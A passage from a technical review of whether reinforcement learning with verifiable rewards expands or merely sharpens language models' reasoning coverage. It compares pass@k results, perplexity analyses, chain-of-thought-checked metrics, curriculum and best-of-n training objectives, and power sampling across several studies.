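The clearest gains came from Reasoning Gym, a set of generated puzzles on which the ProRL models had trained. On three of its tasks, ProRL-1.5B-v1 was still ahead of its base model at the largest number of attempts tested. On a hard graph-colouring task, it was right 96% of the time with one attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, it scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the base model 40%.

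The base model often answered Reasoning Gym questions correctly but in a format that the verifier rejected. Wu and colleagues therefore clarified the prompts and wrote code to standardize fractions, spacing and other notation before checking answers. Otherwise, a model that had only learned the expected format would have seemed to have learned new reasoning.

### Training length, algorithm and temperature

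The crossover point moves as training continues. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. They held out another 821 for testing and also tested on different material, using MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems. The table shows pass@1 and pass@256 in percent.

| Training steps | Training problems, @1 / @256 | Omni-MATH test, @1 / @256 | MATH500, @1 / @256 |
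|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but by only about 3 points on the Omni-MATH test problems. Pass@256 fell on all three sets over those steps, including the training problems. After 150 steps, the trained model still solved more MATH500 problems within 256 attempts than the base model did, but after 300 steps it solved one fewer. Stopping early would therefore have kept most of the test-set gain in pass@1 and lost much less coverage.

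Wu and colleagues found a similar decline when they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On OlympiadBench, the number of questions gained fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, and the number lost rose from 22 to 61. On two other benchmarks the trained model was briefly ahead of its base model at 256 attempts but finished behind it.

The choice of algorithm mattered less. Yue and colleagues ran GRPO, PPO and four related methods in the same framework and measured the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. This difference, which they call the sampling efficiency gap, would be zero if one trained output did as well as a perfect selector choosing among 256 base outputs. They report gaps above 40 points for all six methods, which holds on the Omni-MATH test problems (41 to 45 points) but not on MATH500 (21 to 23 points). At 256 attempts, all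 six trained models still led the base model on MATH500, and three matched it or led by a few problems on the Omni-MATH test set. The GRPO results come from step 150, so these results at 256 attempts probably reflect short training.

They then looked for a setting that would remove the loss of coverage:

- Raising the group size from 8 to 32 outputs per problem slightly improved coverage, but the base model still overtook the trained one. That run stopped at 220 steps because of its cost.
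- Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. In theory a penalty towards the base model should protect coverage, so this one was either too weak or acted on a run that was far from its optimum.
- Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's helped a little, but not enough to catch up.

The temperature result suggests that less random wording does not fully explain the loss. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 outputs per question and measured the entropy, or unpredictability, of each next token and of the final answers. Training lowered the entropy of ProRL's final answers from 1.30 to 0.66 but raised its token entropy from 0.44 to 0.52. DAPO-32B changed in the same way. A model can thus write more varied text and still return the same answer more often. If that answer is wrong, additional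 attempts help little.

Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, repeated the pass@k comparison on the newer Qwen3-14B with 30 mathematics problems. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and pass@4 to pass@16 by about 4.8 points. At 64 attempts, the base model solved 20 problems and the trained model 19, and the trained model solved none of the 10 that the base model had missed. The one-problem difference could easily be chance, so the result agrees with the larger studies but adds little to them. Precision cannot explain the result, because both models ran in the same 16-bit format. The "Q4" in the trained checkpoint's label refers to the experiment, not to 4-bit weights.

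More seriously, the run appears to have damaged the model in general. With thinking mode on, the model's AIME accuracy fell from 45.8% to 22.2% after this training, which updated all of its weights. After a second 14B run with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed, accuracy was 46.7%. Trained models may therefore lose some coverage because of how the training updates the weights rather than because of the reward.

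### Whether the base model already had the solutions

Yue and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than that base models catch up. They argue that all the reasoning paths the trained model uses already exist in the base model's output distribution. Their direct evidence is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. For an output of T tokens it is

exp(−(1/T) · Σ ln P(token)),

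where the sum runs over all tokens and P is the probability that the model gave to each one. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token.

They picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and had Qwen2.5-7B-Base and its trained version each generate 16 outputs per problem. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's outputs was as low as its perplexity on the most predictable of its own outputs. They concluded that the base model was highly likely to generate such outputs itself.

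Two problems are very few, and perplexity is a weak test of this claim because it averages over the whole text and can hide one improbable step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution has a perplexity of 1.20 under the base model. If the probability of one token fell from near certainty to 1 in 10,000, the perplexity would rise only to 1.21, but the base model would take this route at most once in 10,000 attempts. Training seems to change token probabilities unevenly in this way. Verma compared his trained and base models token by token on 32 short mathematical texts and found that 5% of the tokens accounted for half of the total change in log-probability. Nearly all of the change was at points where the base model had been unsure.

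Wu and colleagues got more information from perplexity by measuring it on solutions written by other models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They scored these solutions under the base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and under ProRL. On questions that ProRL had lost, its perplexity was always higher than the base model's. On Sonnet 4's solutions to AIME 2024 problems, perplexity was 1.70 under the base model and 2.12 under ProRL. On questions that ProRL had gained, its perplexity was lower, at 1.28 compared with the base model's 1.41 on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to OlympiadBench problems. This supports the view that the gained and lost questions reflect real changes in the model as well as sampling noise.

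Training on another model's solutions can raise the whole pass@k curve. Yue and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was well above that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every number of attempts. A network of this size can therefore cover more problems than the base model does.

Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one with DAPO and the other with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given solutions. On Minerva, the DAPO model was ahead at one attempt, with 40.8% against 36.0%. At 256 attempts it reached 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for the fine-tuned model and 63.2% for the base model. Fine-tuning matched or improved the base model's coverage on all six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO lowered coverage on four and raised it on the two AIME sets by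 one or two problems out of 30.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

All the mathematics results above count an output as a success if its final answer is right. Wen and colleagues object that this favours base models at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts, and a language model's guesses are better than random.

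One of their examples concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The question put the intersection of the diagonals at the origin, but Qwen2.5-32B placed it elsewhere and wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square. It still reached the correct answer, 480, so its output counts as much as a proof in pass@k.

Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an output only if both its final answer and its chain of thought, the written reasoning, are correct. They estimate it from a pool of outputs in the same way as pass@k.

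There were too many long solutions to check them all by hand, so the team used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, as a judge. It looked for calculation errors, logical errors, misused concepts and missing steps, and gave a yes-or-no verdict. The judge assessed each solution three times, and the team plotted results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice and all three times. They checked some verdicts by hand on the hardest problems.

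Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after DAPO training. Measured by pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and in places overtook it, as in the earlier study. Measured by CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. Its lead was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorized the answers. On MATH500 and AMC 2023 the difference was small, because the base model soon solved most of the problems with correct reasoning. On Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers, since DAPO's training data contained only mathematics with whole-number answers.

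The judge can reject good reasoning or accept bad reasoning, and a large K magnifies the second kind of error. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,024 outputs reach the right answer by bad reasoning and that the judge wrongly accepts 3% of such solutions. If its three verdicts are independent, there is about a 0.3% chance that any of the 100 passes all three. If the judge repeats the same mistake each time, the chance is 95%. Wrongly accepting solutions mostly helps the base model, which produces more unsound ones, so it cannot explain the trained model's lead.

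The judge could be wrongly rejecting short but sound solutions as incomplete, which could explain part of it. Its instructions count missing steps as errors, and the base model writes much less than the trained model. Wu and colleagues measured an average of 1,426 tokens per output before DAPO training and 4,989 after it.

Wen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why RLVR should improve reasoning even though it rewards only answers. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β the same probability for unsound reasoning, and p the share of outputs with sound reasoning. In GRPO with large groups, the average advantage of a sound output is (1 − p)(α − β)/σ and that of an unsound output is −p(α − β)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, training on average favours sound reasoning.

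With p = 20%, α = 90% and β = 10%, the average advantage is +1.46 for sound outputs and −0.36 for unsound ones. But every correct output gets the same advantage of +1.69, whether or not it is sound, and 31% of the rewarded outputs in this example are unsound. The theorem is about averages, so training can still reinforce particular lucky shortcuts. Both effects appeared in the team's own training run. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose steadily, but on the easier training questions, where nearly every answer was correct after 180 steps, a substantial share of the outputs still contained flawed reasoning.

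Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked some solutions by hand. They took the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that a model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time, and read every solution with a correct answer. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On image problems, the result was 7 of 8 for both models.

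On AIME 2024, they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Base to answer without reasoning and removed the 12 problems it occasionally got right this way. Base models still overtook trained models on the remaining 18. Among the hard problems in that set, the base model had a sound solution for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. They left out a seventh problem for the base model because they could not tell whether its reasoning was correct.

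These checks make it unlikely that guessing produced the whole crossover for the 7B models, since unsound solutions were no more common for the base model than for the trained one. They are weaker evidence about AIME at 32B, where Wen and colleagues found their largest effect, because six problems is a small sample and the filter removed the problems where guessing matters most.

The coding results are a better answer, because a program must pass every unit test and guessing one that does is close to impossible. The base models still overtook the trained ones on three programming benchmarks. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* introduced two of these, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which use larger sets of test cases. Wen and colleagues point to a contrary report from AceReason-Nemotron's developers, who found that their trained model kept its lead on LiveCodeBench v6. When Wu and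 colleagues gave the 7B version and its base model 2,048 attempts each, the base model solved 64.1% of the problems and the trained model 63.4%, a difference of one problem. Wrong reasoning therefore seems to account for much of the crossover on AIME, but not for the loss of coverage in code.

### What a finite number of attempts can establish

Comparing models at k attempts shows which problems each one solves within k attempts, but it cannot show that a model could never produce a solution. A language model gives every possible token a probability above zero, so with enough attempts it would write any text of finite length, including a correct solution to any problem that has one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the same is true of a program that picks tokens at random. The claim that the base model "already contains" a solution is therefore informative only if we also know how many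 attempts the model needs to produce it.

Failure at a given k also leaves a range of possible success rates. If a model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, its true success rate is below about 0.037%, or 1 in 2,700, with 95% confidence. The rate could be 1 in 10,000, in which case a million attempts would almost certainly solve the problem, or 1 in 10 billion, in which case they almost certainly wouldn't.

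For the same reason, whether a gain counts as new ability depends on k. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in a million to 1 in 10. At 1,024 attempts, the base model has a 0.1% chance of solving the problem, so the gain clearly looks like new ability. At 10 million attempts, the base model almost certainly solves it, so the same gain looks like sharpening.

Equal numbers of attempts also don't use equal amounts of computation. At the average lengths Wu and colleagues measured, one output from DAPO-32B uses as many tokens as 3.5 outputs from its base model, so the base model would overtake it earlier if both had the same number of tokens. ProRL's average output shortened from 10,422 tokens to 6,479, so its base model would overtake it later.

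## Training runs that try to pass the base model's limits

Several research groups have changed how they train to see whether a trained model can still outperform its base model when both get many attempts. They have trained for longer, trained on single steps of a problem, added a few worked solutions from a stronger model, started from an earlier base model, or rewarded success over many attempts instead of one. Most report wider coverage. The strength of each result depends partly on how many times the team sampled the base model before deciding it couldn't solve a problem.

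### Longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) try to widen coverage by training for longer, a method they call ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They argue that this expands a model's reasoning boundaries.

Wu and colleagues found that the 1.5B base model solved 2,563 of 3,404 mathematics questions within 8,192 attempts per question. ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved 2,436, and so did ProRL-1.5B-v2, which trained for longer. Compared with v1, v2 solved 12 more of the questions that the base model missed and 12 fewer of those the base model solved.

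ProRL-1.5B-v1 did better against its base model on the Reasoning Gym puzzles it had trained on, although its large lead in graph colouring had disappeared by 2,048 attempts. If the comparison had stopped earlier, graph colouring would have looked like a new ability.

### Small gains that multiply along a chain

Many problems require several steps, and one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. A modest improvement at each step can therefore greatly increase the chance of a correct answer.

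Suppose a base model adds two five-digit numbers correctly 35% of the time, and the trained model does so 99.98% of the time. The base model needs about 20 attempts at a sum to have the same chance of at least one correct answer as the trained model has in one attempt. If a question instead contains ten sums that must all be right, and errors on different sums are independent, the base model succeeds with probability 0.35^10, or about 0.003%, and the trained model with probability 0.9998^10, or 99.8%. The base model then needs about 225,000 attempts to match one attempt by the trained model.

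The two models add equally well in both cases, and only the number of sums per check has changed. A user who could check each sum separately would need at most 20 attempts per sum, or 200 short attempts in total.

The 225,000 figure also depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose instead that the base model picks a sound method 35% of the time, and that this choice determines whether it gets all ten sums right or all ten wrong. It would then solve the whole question 35% of the time, and 15 attempts would match the trained model.

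Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) base their explanation of RLVR on this multiplication in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. In their example, training raises each step's success rate from 30% to 70%. The table extends the example to other lengths, again assuming independent steps.

| Steps in the chain | Base model, one output | Trained model, one output | Base outputs worth one trained output |
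|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 9% | 49% | 7.1 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 34% | 15 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 17% | 76 |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 2.8% | 4,900 |

The idea was tested on generated problems in four invented algebraic systems. One encodes whole numbers in base 7 with letters for digits, and another describes moves of a Rubik's cube. In each system, the model has to combine elements and give the result in a standard form. Six models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families were trained with GRPO for 100 steps on 12,800 problems that each needed exactly one operation, then tested on 800 problems that needed two to five.

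Each test problem was sampled 128 times before and after training. Of the problems that a base model failed every time, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and those problems averaged 60%. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as chains got longer, as expected if the success rates of the separate steps multiply. The product of those rates also correlated with the model's success on the full problem, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. This supports the view that most of the gain comes from more reliable steps, though a high correlation doesn't show that the product matches the actual success rate.

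Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if 128 attempts all fail. Those failures show only that the success rate is probably below 2.3%. In their five-step example, the base model succeeds 0.24% of the time, so it would have about a 27% chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts and a 95% chance within 1,230. The gains are still large. If training raises the success rate on a problem from below 2.3% to 60%, one trained output is as likely to succeed as the best of at least 39 base outputs, and perhaps many thousands.

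Some of the gain may also come from the models learning what form of answer the verifier accepts. This could explain why their average reward on the one-step training problems started near zero and rose sharply. Wu and colleagues had to correct for this effect on Reasoning Gym.

Training also made some single steps less reliable. Llama and Gemma models improved most on operations they had been bad at but got worse at some they had mastered, while Qwen models lost much less. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an objective that rewards the average over all problems, so training can improve one skill while weakening another. If a weakened step occurs in many longer problems, it also lowers the trained model's success on them, because the success rates of the steps multiply.

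### New ability or many small reweightings

Wang and colleagues regard the results as evidence of new ability because they define a capability as the ability to solve a given problem within a limited number of attempts. They side with Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), who argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. Wang and colleagues say that such studies, often on synthetic tasks, find large improvements in pass@k.

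The same change also fits the definition of sharpening. In the addition example, training multiplies the probability of a correct sum by 2.9, so an output that needs ten correct sums becomes about 36,000 times as likely. The base model could already produce that output, but only rarely.

Reweighting better describes the change in individual steps, because the models improved at operations they could often already do. But for someone with a fixed number of attempts, the practical result is a new ability.

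No training group in the experiment contained a chain of two or more operations, so training cannot have amortized a search for chains. The model searched for single steps, which were much easier to find, and the gain carried over to problems where direct search would have taken far more attempts. The number of outputs sampled in training therefore doesn't limit how many base-model attempts a trained output can replace on a longer problem.

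### Worked solutions for problems the model cannot solve

In ordinary RLVR, the model learns nothing from a question when every output in the group fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) give the model a little outside help on such questions and then continue reinforcement learning.

Their procedure has three stages:

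1. They sample every training question up to 256 times with each of three random seeds and record which attempt first succeeds.
2. They pick 20 to 43 questions that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts or not at all. A teacher model writes a structured solution to each, and they fine-tune the model on these solutions.
3. They run GRPO on questions in a chosen range of difficulty. The range has to include enough questions that the model sometimes solves, because otherwise most groups would fail entirely.

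They then sample the questions again and repeat the whole procedure, for three rounds in total.

A few solutions could matter because even a small rise in a question's pass rate makes a group much more likely to contain a success to learn from.

The experiments covered five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. The curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The curriculum's gain averaged about 12 points on the two AIME sets, or three to four problems out of 30, and 5.5 points on MATH500. Results for ordinary RLVR varied widely, from a gain of 24.4 points for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 to a loss of 18.2 points for the Llama model on MATH500. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR beat the curriculum on both AIME 2025 and MATH500.

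Cai and colleagues also counted the problems that each model failed to solve in 256 attempts. The last column is calculated from those totals before and after training.

| Base model | Unsolved before training | Of these, solved afterwards | Solved before, unsolved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86 | 53 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 29 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 170 | 90 | 21 |
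| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 161 | 39 | 6 |
| Total | 538 | 226 | 38 |

Wu and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary RLVR, where every trained model lost more problems than it gained. The curriculum's result cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher's solutions contain information that the base model might never have produced. Wu and colleagues had already found that supervised fine-tuning on given solutions protects or widens coverage. Cai and colleagues report results for the base model, ordinary RLVR and the full curriculum. A model that received the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning would show how much each part contributes.

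There is also reason to be cautious about the data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reportedly solved 53 of the 86 problems it supposedly could not solve before, which make up 53 of the 226 newly solved problems. But its pass@256 scores on the three benchmarks imply that only 53 problems were unsolved to begin with.

Some base scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long reasoning, solved 15.2% of MATH500 with one attempt, while Yue and colleagues measured 34.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model without that preparation. A tight output limit or a mismatched answer format could explain the low score, in which case part of the gain came from the model adapting to the test conditions.

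Cai and colleagues point out that 256 failures show only that the success rate is probably below 1.2%. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time would fail all 256 attempts 28% of the time, but would solve it at least once in 600 attempts 95% of the time. The 226 problems became much easier to solve, but the data cannot show that the base models were unable to solve them.

### Reinforcement learning before supervised fine-tuning

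The result also depends on which model is treated as the base model. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with and without this fine-tuning.

One team trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens of text, a fifth of it mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They trained some copies directly with GRPO on school mathematics questions, and others first on one worked solution per question and then with GRPO on the same questions. They tested all of them on GSM8K with up to 32 attempts per problem.

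Reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained copy raised both pass@1 and pass@32. For the copy that had seen 4 billion tokens, pass@1 rose from about 2% to 18%. When supervised fine-tuning came first, pass@32 rose during fine-tuning and then fell slightly during reinforcement learning, while pass@1 kept rising. This sharpening pattern appeared only when the model had already seen solutions to the questions. Bansal and colleagues suggest that in that case reinforcement learning refines what the model has learned, whereas a model that hasn't seen solutions has to find its own.

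Coverage fell relative to the fine-tuned model, but the model that went through both stages still had much better coverage than the pretrained copy because fine-tuning had raised it so much. Someone who took the pretrained copy as the base model would conclude that the whole pipeline had widened coverage.

Bansal and colleagues' data don't support their general conclusion that sharpening is largely an artefact of the earlier fine-tuning. The main study of sharpening, by Yue and colleagues, contradicts it. Its mathematics comparisons mostly used pretrained models that went directly into GRPO, and these models still fell behind their base models after tens or hundreds of attempts. Thirty-two attempts may be too few to reach this crossover.

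The comparison is also uneven, because the pretrained model's prompt included eight worked examples and the trained models' prompts included none. For copies trained on between 4 and 10 billion tokens, the outcome depended on the random seed, and the main results use the favourable one. With the unfavourable seed at 4 billion tokens, pass@1 barely rose and pass@32 fell.

On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning alone did worse than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the pretraining narrowed the gap. A model with 4 billion parameters and the original data did better overall but gained no more from reinforcement learning. This fits the multiplication argument, since more practice with relevant steps would let training reach more chains.

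Having many solutions per question helped coverage more than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on all the solutions in the training data, an average of 23 per question, gave higher pass@8 and pass@32 than direct reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@8 and pass@32.

Bansal and colleagues also applied both methods at every training step and averaged their updates. The combination gave the highest pass@32 of any recipe with one solution per question, but a lower pass@1 than either method alone.

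### Objectives that reward success over many attempts

Ordinary training maximises the probability that one output passes, although a user with a verifier may care whether any of 32 outputs passes. Training can aim at that directly. To see what changes, take a question with pass rate p. A training step that tries to raise pass@N pushes p upwards with a strength proportional to

N(1 − p)^(N−1),

which is the derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^N. This weight is large when the model rarely succeeds and almost zero once N attempts would nearly always succeed.

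Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose a compromise called MaxRL. Instead of the average pass rate, they aim to maximise the average of its logarithm, which has the expansion

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Each power (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. Raising ln p therefore reduces the chance of failure for every k, with less weight on larger k. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of the series for ln p. MaxRL keeps the first T terms, where T grows with the number of outputs sampled per question.

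The table compares how strongly each objective pushes up the pass rate. For GRPO, it lists the large-group weight, 1/√(p(1 − p)).

| Current pass rate | Average reward | GRPO | Pass@32 | MaxRL with 32 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 23.4 | 27.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives a question that the model solves 99% of the time as much weight as one it solves 1% of the time. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that this contributes to the loss of coverage when the training set contains many easy questions. Training for pass@32 has the opposite weakness. It gives the model almost no incentive to raise its solve rate on a question from 50% to 99%, which a user who takes a single output needs.

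MaxRL changes one line of code in an ordinary training program. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. MaxRL divides by the average instead. If 1 of 16 outputs passes, its advantage is +15 under MaxRL and +3.87 under GRPO. If 15 pass, each passing output gets +0.07 under MaxRL and +0.26 under GRPO. With MaxRL, the model still learns nothing from a group with no passing outputs, so it has to find a first solution before it can improve.

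Tajwar and colleagues tested it at several scales. On generated mazes, they trained a small network with 4 to 128 outputs per question. MaxRL with 16 outputs beat GRPO with 128 at every k tested. The GRPO model's pass@k was almost the same as its pass@1, so if it failed a maze once, it nearly always failed it again. They also trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct for 50 epochs on the GSM8K training set. GRPO reached its best pass@1 sooner but lost a lot of coverage. MaxRL overtook it after about 30 epochs and stayed above the base model's pass@k for much of the run.

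The largest test used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 math problems with 16 outputs per problem. Each model was evaluated on four benchmarks, and MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both the base model and the GRPO model in seven of the eight cases. RLVR therefore does not always lead to the crossover that Yue and colleagues found, at least within the range of attempts tested.

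The headline claim of up to 20 times better test-time efficiency compares MaxRL with GRPO, not with the base model. With a perfect verifier to pick out the correct output, a MaxRL model needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer outputs than a GRPO model to reach the same accuracy. These ratios can be large even when the accuracies are close, because pass@k curves flatten out. If a GRPO model needed 1,000 attempts to go from 60% to 61% and a MaxRL model reached 61% after 52, the ratio would be 19, although the gap in accuracy could stay within a few points. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how many base-model samples a MaxRL output is worth.

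Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, had already trained models for best-of-n. With Gemma 2B, their methods raised pass@32 on competition mathematics from 60.0% to 67.0%, and pass@16 on Chen and colleagues' Python problems from 61.6% to 67.1%. When a verifier had to choose one of the 32 mathematics answers, accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.8%, so the verifier still chose a wrong answer on more than half of the problems that had a correct one among the 32. The experiments used at most 32 attempts, so they cannot show whether the advantage lasts to the hundreds of attempts at which other models fell behind.

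Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, extended the idea to partial credit. Their reward for a program is the share of unit tests it passes, and max@k is the expected score of the best of k programs. They first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO on competition programming problems from CodeContests. Pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. With a strict pass/fail reward, pass@1 fell to 9.2% and pass@128 to 22.7%.

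Training for max@k rewards an output according to the best scores in the groups of k outputs it could belong to. Suppose three programs score 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, and k is 2. The programs scoring 0.2 and 0.5 each belong to one pair with a best score of 0.5 and one with a best score of 1.0, so they receive the same reward. The best program receives more because both of its pairs have a best score of 1.0. Ordinary training would give the weakest program the lowest reward. Under max@k, a poor attempt doesn't lower a group's score if another attempt in the group does better, so the model has more room to vary its outputs.

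The table shows scores from 0 to 1 after one pass over the training data. The team kept the CodeContests test problems out of training and used the other four benchmarks only for testing.

| Benchmark | Base model, max@1 | Trained for max@k, max@1 | Base model, max@128 | Trained for max@k, max@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 0.317 | 0.370 | 0.710 | 0.718 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.266 | 0.338 | 0.598 | 0.616 |
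| LiveBench | 0.158 | 0.184 | 0.241 | 0.278 |
| CodeForces | 0.061 | 0.080 | 0.226 | 0.255 |
| MBPP | 0.070 | 0.146 | 0.619 | 0.710 |

The scores improved at both ends, but the gain at 128 attempts was tiny on CodeContests and large only on MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. Max@128 also doesn't measure coverage, because a program that passes nine of ten tests can raise it without solving the problem. Other methods that train for best-of-n did worse. Three of the four that Bagirov and colleagues compared with their own had a lower max@128 than the base model on at least four of the five benchmarks, so training for best-of-n doesn't guarantee a better score with many attempts.

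Ordinary reinforcement learning with partial credit could also pass the base model. When Bagirov and colleagues trained it for four passes over the data instead of one, with three updates per batch, its max@128 on LiveCodeBench rose from 0.608 to 0.627, compared with 0.598 for the base model. On CodeContests it reached 0.703, below the base model's 0.710. Yue and colleagues saw coverage fall as training went on, so the effect of longer training seems to depend on the reward and the task.

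## Tests of where the gain comes from: sharper sampling and borrowed tokens

If training only moves probability towards outputs that the base model already produces, sharper sampling from the base model should match the trained model's accuracy. Several teams have tested this. Their results bear on three claims that discussions of RLVR often merge:

- The gain is sparse in tokens, meaning that a few choices within each output account for most of it.
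- The gain is recoverable from the base model alone, without a verifier or the trained model.
- The gain is equivalent to more samples, meaning that enough base outputs and a good selector can replace one trained output.

Each claim can be true without the others. For example, if the whole gain came from one word that the base model almost never writes, the gain would be as sparse as possible, but repeated sampling would take a very long time to reproduce it.

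### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a way to sharpen a base model without training it. They sample from the power distribution, which raises each output's base-model probability to a power α and rescales the results to sum to 1. With their usual setting of α = 4, an output twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. As α grows without limit, the distribution puts all its probability on the most probable output and becomes the sharpened model that Huang and colleagues study.

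Lowering the temperature differs from sampling from the power distribution because it sharpens each next-token choice separately and ignores what can follow. Suppose an answer has two tokens. If the first is A, only one second token is possible, so that output has a probability of 40%. If the first is B, two second tokens are equally likely, so each output has a probability of 30%. At a temperature of 1/4, the weights are 0.4⁴ for A and 0.6⁴ for B, so A is sampled 16% of the time. Under the power distribution with α = 4, the weights are 0.4⁴ for A and 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ for B, so A is sampled 61% of the time, because it leads to the most probable complete output.

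Sampling from the power distribution directly is impractical, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible output. Karan and Du instead use Metropolis–Hastings, a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method that needs only the ratio between two outputs' probabilities. Their sampler works as follows:

1. The model extends the text by one block, a sixteenth of the maximum length.
2. The sampler picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
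3. The sampler keeps either the new version or the old one, depending on their probabilities.
4. After ten rewrites, it moves on to the next block.

When the base model itself writes the new versions, the chance of keeping one simplifies to

min(1, (P(new)/P(old))^(α−1)),

where P is the base model's probability for the whole text so far. The sampler always keeps a more probable version. With α = 4, it keeps a version that is half as probable one time in eight.

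If the output fills all 16 blocks, the model generates more than 40 times as many tokens as the output contains. Power sampling is therefore a search that uses the base model's probabilities in place of a verifier.

Karan and Du tested three models with 7 billion parameters or fewer on four benchmarks. They report that power sampling nearly matched GRPO on MATH500, which covers the subject the GRPO model was trained on. Power sampling beat GRPO on the Python problems from Chen and colleagues and on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions with no checkable answers. Power sampling's pass@k was also well above the GRPO model's.

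Power sampling tests only a narrow version of the sharpening claim, because it favors solutions that are probable under the base model, whereas RLVR favors solutions that pass the verifier. If a wrong solution is 10 times as probable as the correct one, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 10,000 times as probable. RLVR would instead raise the probability of the correct solution. Power sampling can therefore fail on a problem even when the base model is able to produce the correct solution.

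### Later results for power sampling

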